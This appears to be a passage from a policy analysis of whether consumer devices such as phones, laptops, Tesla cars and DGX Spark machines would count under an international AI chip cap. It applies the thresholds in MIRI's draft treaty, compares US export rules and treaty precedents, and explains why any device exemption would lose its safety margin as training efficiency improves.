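IDC reported in October 2026 that many buyers were keeping their phones longer as prices rose. Mobile News' *Memory crunch set to wipe 12 per cent off smartphone shipments* reports the same from CCS Insight, another research firm. IDC expects phone shipments to fall 16.2% in China in 2027, compared with 12.6% worldwide.

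Suppose an international cap took effect at the start of 2028, and every phone sold from 2029 had enough memory for a good small model. If annual sales stayed at the 982 million IDC forecasts for 2028, half the world's phones would have that memory by spring 2031. Heavy AI users might get these phones sooner, since they probably upgrade early and manufacturers could start preparing while governments were still negotiating.

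Demand would keep growing in the meantime. If it grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity has since 2022, it would by then be about 50 times as high as when the cap began. Even if the cap slowed growth to a doubling each year, demand would be almost ten times as high.

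## Whether devices must be counted under a cap

Phones with more memory would help a capped country only if the cap excluded phones, which depends on how negotiators define an AI chip. The most detailed wording so far is in the November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI.

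### What MIRI's draft covers

The draft does not cap a country's total stock of chips. Countries could keep their accelerators and continue running existing models, while inspectors checked that nobody used the chips to train much more capable ones. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. The United States and China, which would jointly run the agreement, could also limit how many AI chips factories make each year. Over time, that limit would work like a chip cap, and any chip cap would need definitions like the draft's.

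Scher and colleagues define AI chips as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations" and list NPUs among them. The term may also include other hardware that people can repurpose for AI.

A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they are on the same site, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. Each country would have 120 days to gather its covered clusters in declared facilities, where inspectors would monitor them. Smaller sets could stay where they are, unmonitored, as long as nobody combined them into a covered cluster. Governments would also make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, to detect anyone assembling a new cluster.

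Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than almost any individual spends on computers. MIRI's *Summary* compares a set this size to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, might find one with 1,000, and could struggle to find sets of fewer than 100. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same limit, but a footnote describes this as twice the book's "clearly-safe limit".

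In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit because someone could have hidden thousands of chips in small groups, each below the existing limit, and used them together to train a model over the internet. The new wording, in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), also covers any set of chips with more than 1,280 GB of "accelerator memory", the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that such a scheme would now cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many separate groups.

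The memory limit makes it less clear whether devices must be counted. MIRI's explanation of the change refers to high-bandwidth memory, which phones and laptops don't have. But an NPU uses the device's ordinary memory, and if that counts as accelerator memory, far fewer devices would reach the limit.

### Export rules and other proposals

United States export rules already distinguish AI chips from consumer chips by their total performance, their performance relative to their size, and whether the maker markets them for data centres, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Officials have had to revise these criteria because the first version did not keep up with new chips.

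In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited many countries to about 50,000 H100s each. It was the closest any government has come to a chip cap by country, although it limited imports rather than everything a country owned. The rule did not count gaming chips. The Trump administration withdrew it a few months later.

The treatment of phones could have mattered a lot under that rule. If a country had 50 million flagship phones, they would equal 1.1 million H100s on paper, or 23 times the country's allowance. If those phones were used to write short answers for 5% of the day, they would match only about 1,400 H100s, or less than 3% of the allowance.

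The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China also covers only accelerators. It does not limit the chips China makes for itself or the phones its people own. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Nvidia had tailored the H20 to the Chinese market under the old limit, which shows how a manufacturer can design a product to stay just within a rule.

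Other proposals say little about devices. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Only two, one of them MIRI's draft, include caps on chip production. The paper leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of its analysis, and says that others will have to study whether people could use them to break an agreement.

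### MIRI's wording applied to phones, cars and offices

The next table shows how many devices it would take to exceed each of MIRI's limits. The last column assumes that memory shared with the rest of the device counts.

| Device | TPP of each | Memory of each | Number that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents | Number that exceeds 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone (45 TOPS) | 360 | 12 GB | 705 | 107 |
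| Office laptop (50 TOPS) | 400 | 16 GB | 634 | 81 |
| Tesla with an AI4 computer | 800–1,200 | 16 GB | 212–317 | 81 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark desktop machine | 2,000 | 128 GB | 127 | 11 |

A single phone has about 2% of the computing capacity of an H100, so it is not a covered cluster. It is less clear whether a phone contains an AI chip. The definition lists NPUs, but a phone's NPU is usually one block of a chip designed mainly for other work. In their notes on chip production, Scher and colleagues treat smartphone chips as a separate category and say inspectors could distinguish them from AI chips, which have large high-bandwidth memory.

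Some of the draft's rules apply to every AI chip, however small. Governments would track each new chip from the factory until someone installed it in a declared facility, and would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved it. If a phone's NPU counted as an AI chip, these rules would apply to more than a billion phones a year. Scher and colleagues cannot have intended this, and they say an annex would have to define AI chips more precisely.

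Phones would face some restrictions even if their chips did not count as AI chips. Governments would have to authorise and track sales of any advanced chip to countries outside the agreement. An advanced chip is one made with a manufacturing process of 28 nanometres or better, which includes the main chip of any recent smartphone.

A single Tesla with an AI4 computer has 5–8% of the capacity of an H100 and is not covered either. A car with two of Nvidia's Thor computers would slightly exceed one H100-equivalent at the advertised speed, enough for governments to monitor its sale. But the draft counts only dense operations, which probably halves the figure. The omission of cars seems intended, since the draft even allows special permission for large training runs for self-driving vehicles.

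Whether a fleet of parked cars that serves requests must be counted depends on whether cars in separate garages "perform workloads together". The operator could argue that they don't, because each car runs a complete model, answers its own requests and never contacts another car. An inspector could reply that one company sends work to all of them and could send them a different program the next day.

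The inspector has the stronger case. Five million AI4 cars would equal 250,000 to 380,000 H100s on paper, more than 15,000 times the limit, and the draft is meant to prevent anyone from controlling that much capacity without monitoring. But the draft's remedy doesn't suit cars, because their owners can't keep them in a declared facility. The company would have to shut the service down, even though the draft allows people to run existing models. Negotiators who wanted to permit such fleets could have inspectors monitor the servers that send out the work, but the inspectors would also need a way to check what the cars actually run.

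An office with 700 laptops would exceed the limit even if the laptops never worked together, because they add up to 17.7 H100-equivalents on one site. Read literally, the draft would require the company to put them in a declared facility and the government to give two weeks' notice before an employee took one home. If shared memory counts, the same would apply to an office with 81 laptops.

This result is clearly unintended. Even 700 laptops with the faster Snapdragon X2 would match only one or two H100s at writing short answers for many users. The bandwidth rule doesn't help because it adds up all the links, so 26 laptops with ordinary one-gigabit office connections could exceed 25 gigabits a second. Negotiators could fix this by counting devices together only if someone uses them for a shared workload, or by limiting the speed of each link instead of the sum.

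Offices and studios with more powerful PCs are harder to classify. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That is true of PCs with good graphics cards, but not of a typical laptop's NPU. Roughly 50 to 160 PCs with such cards would exceed the limit, so some internet cafés and animation studios would be covered. Their owners probably don't want to train AI, but their hardware would be much more useful for it than a room full of laptops.

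A stack of eleven DGX Spark desktop machines costs about $50,000, a tenth of the price of 16 H100s. It has only 1.4 H100-equivalents of arithmetic speed but exceeds the memory limit. The limits seem meant to cover such a stack if it is part of a secret training network, but perhaps not if it serves a small company. Five Sparks, enough to hold the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, would stay below the limits on both memory and arithmetic speed.

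### Leaving devices out

The simplest rule would exempt every phone, laptop, car and home computer. Inspectors could not check billions of smartphones without searching people's homes and pockets. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

Exempting devices would also leave little computing power uncounted at first, since a billion phones writing short answers for 5% of the day would match only about 28,000 H100s. Inspectors could find far more capacity by looking for missing AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts,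 enough for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

Opponents of a complete exemption worry that people would pool consumer hardware. Cryptocurrency miners already pool their computers for money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that training a model on many gaming cards at once, if it were possible, would cause major problems for inspectors, and that preventing it could seriously harm privacy. The paper adds that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably discover any large attempt.

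That reply works better for secret training than for inference. A company that paid car owners to let their cars answer AI requests would have no reason to hide, because the exemption would make its business legal. Manufacturers could also sell AI hardware as consumer products. A million DGX Sparks would equal about 126,000 H100s in rated computing power, and a company could put them in a warehouse. Workshops in China already rebuild gaming cards for servers.

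Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for this problem. The treaty limited battleships but not the number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, and the major navies then competed to build cruisers of about that size. Another treaty limited cruisers in 1930.

### Counting devices from factory and sales records

Governments could count devices without inspecting them. They would multiply the number of each chip made or sold by its TPP, then subtract an estimate for discarded devices. Few companies make advanced processors, so the production figures should be fairly reliable. Governments would have poor records of older devices, but people would replace most phones within about five years.

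Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking chips from the factory would still work even if an agreement covered very small amounts of computing. But they are considering accelerators, which companies install in a known building and leave there. People take phones abroad, sell them second-hand and forget them in drawers, so national totals would become less accurate over time.

Deciding how much each device should count is harder. The 70 million American PCs in Dunnmon and colleagues' estimate are equivalent to 5.3 million H100s if they average 150 TOPS, but only 1.4 million if they average 40. Under a cap equivalent to 5 million H100s, the higher figure would leave the United States no room for data centres.

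A total based on TPP also overstates what most devices can do. In TPP, 44 phones match an H100, but it takes about 36,000 if they write short answers for 5% of the day, so a fair count would divide a phone's TPP by about 800. The TPP of a parked AI4 car that answers 32 people at once for half the day would need almost no reduction. The right reduction therefore depends on how people use a device, which sales records don't include.

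Counting devices could also create bad incentives. If phones counted at their full TPP, every 44 flagship phones would take the place of one accelerator under a country's cap, even if their owners never used AI. Governments might then discourage good phones to keep their data centres.

Supporters of counting could avoid most of these problems by publishing the totals for information rather than applying them to the cap. Each government would publish estimates of the devices sold in its country, and negotiators would reconsider the exemption if devices began to do a substantial share of the country's AI work. Publishing the estimates would be cheap, because market research firms already collect most of the figures, but it would not restrain anyone until the governments agreed on a new rule.

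### Exempting devices below a limit

MIRI's approach is a compromise that exempts small sets of chips but not larger ones. Negotiators can define "small" by performance, memory or networking, and each measure covers hardware that the others miss. For example, a DGX Spark and Nvidia's older Orin car computer have almost the same total processing performance (TPP), but the Spark has enough memory for a model with 200 billion parameters. Neither performance nor memory would identify a fleet of cars unless the rule also considered whether the cars work together.

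Manufacturers could design products just below the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. MIRI's draft reduces this problem by adding up all the chips in a set, so splitting the same capacity among weaker chips doesn't avoid the limit. But adding up everything on one site also covers the office laptops.

A better rule might exempt devices that serve their own users, such as phones, private cars and office laptops. It would count devices that one operator uses to do other people's work, such as Tesla's proposed fleet, its planned units at charging stations and desktop machines filling a warehouse. But a company could turn exempt devices into a network with a software update. Inspectors would have to watch for such services, although any that paid millions of owners would be hard to keep secret.

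Someone must be able to change the limit, whatever it is. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the size threshold for a covered cluster immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. This process could fail when the exemption mattered most, because a country that relied heavily on its devices would have a reason to veto the change.

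### What the cap is meant to limit

If the cap is meant to stop companies from training more capable models, individual devices hardly matter. A 45-TOPS phone running non-stop at 16-bit precision would need about 14 years to perform 10²² operations, the level at which MIRI's draft begins to require approval. A million phones could in theory perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 hours, but they would also have to keep exchanging updates to the model. Uploading a 3-billion-parameter model once, at 16 bits per parameter, would take 40 minutes on a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits a second.

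Researchers are trying to reduce how much data machines must exchange. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) notes that both leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish methods for doing this. A cap aimed at training therefore needs a rule against pooling devices, but it doesn't need to count every phone.

Devices could still help training indirectly by taking over inference and freeing accelerators. Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would see what the freed accelerators were doing and could stop a prohibited run. An agreement that only capped the number of chips would lack this safeguard, so its designers would have more reason to set the cap lower or count the devices that take over inference.

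**Dangerous uses of finished models.** Barnett argues that it is much harder for governments to stop people from using an existing model to design biological weapons or automate AI research than to prevent the model's training, because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The parameters of the best open models take up about a terabyte, so people can copy them easily, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

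Neither an exemption nor a national total would help much in this case. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run such a model, and MIRI's draft exempts them. Inspectors would have to monitor every machine that could run it, perhaps including five Sparks on a desk. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult and concludes that governments should prevent dangerous models from being trained.

If two rivals want to be sure that neither has more AI capacity than the other, large numbers of devices matter even if each is weak. A country with few modern PCs might object to a cap that ignored 5.3 million H100-equivalents in American homes and offices. Published sales totals would be most useful here, because the countries could check each other's figures without inspecting homes. They would still have to agree on how much a phone or a laptop should count, and each would want a weighting that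 favoured it. Until devices do much more AI work than they do now, ignoring them would probably distort the balance less than counting them at full TPP.

### Why an exemption ages

An exemption that is safe when governments agree on it may become unsafe, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. To prevent the same models from being trained secretly, governments would have to reduce the limit of 16 H100-equivalents at the same rate.

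The last column below shows how quickly an exempt set of 16 H100s, running at full speed, could train a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today.

| Years of progress | Limit needed (H100-equivalents) | Hardware of about that size today | Time for 16 H100s to train the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | A well-funded university lab's cluster | 2 years |
| 1 | 5.3 | Five H100s | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.8 | Two H100s | 12 weeks |
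| 3 | 0.6 | Nvidia's Thor car computer, as advertised | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 0.2 | A good consumer PC | 9 days |
| 5 | 0.07 | A Tesla AI4 computer | 3 days |
| 6 | 0.02 | A flagship phone | 1 day |

After six years, the limit would have to fall to about the computing power of a single phone today. That wouldn't make a phone dangerous, because Scher and colleagues set the limit so that a week's training on 16 H100s would produce only a harmless model, and the phone would take just as long to produce a similar one. Leaving the limit unchanged, as in the last column, is the greater problem, because after four years an exempt cluster could take little more than a week to produce a model that the agreement was written to prohibit.

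The speed of this progress is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the fastest rate, the limit would fall to the level of a phone in about 19 months. But progress might slow under a cap, because researchers need accelerators for their experiments.

Governments could not keep lowering the limit indefinitely. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips would fail first as the limit fell, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are far more places to search. With a limit of 0.2 H100-equivalents, inspectors would be looking for individual PCs.

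MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues say the restrictions could extend to work on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, if that work threatened the agreement. They hope to enforce the restrictions partly by interviewing researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Barnett warns that such enforcement would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.
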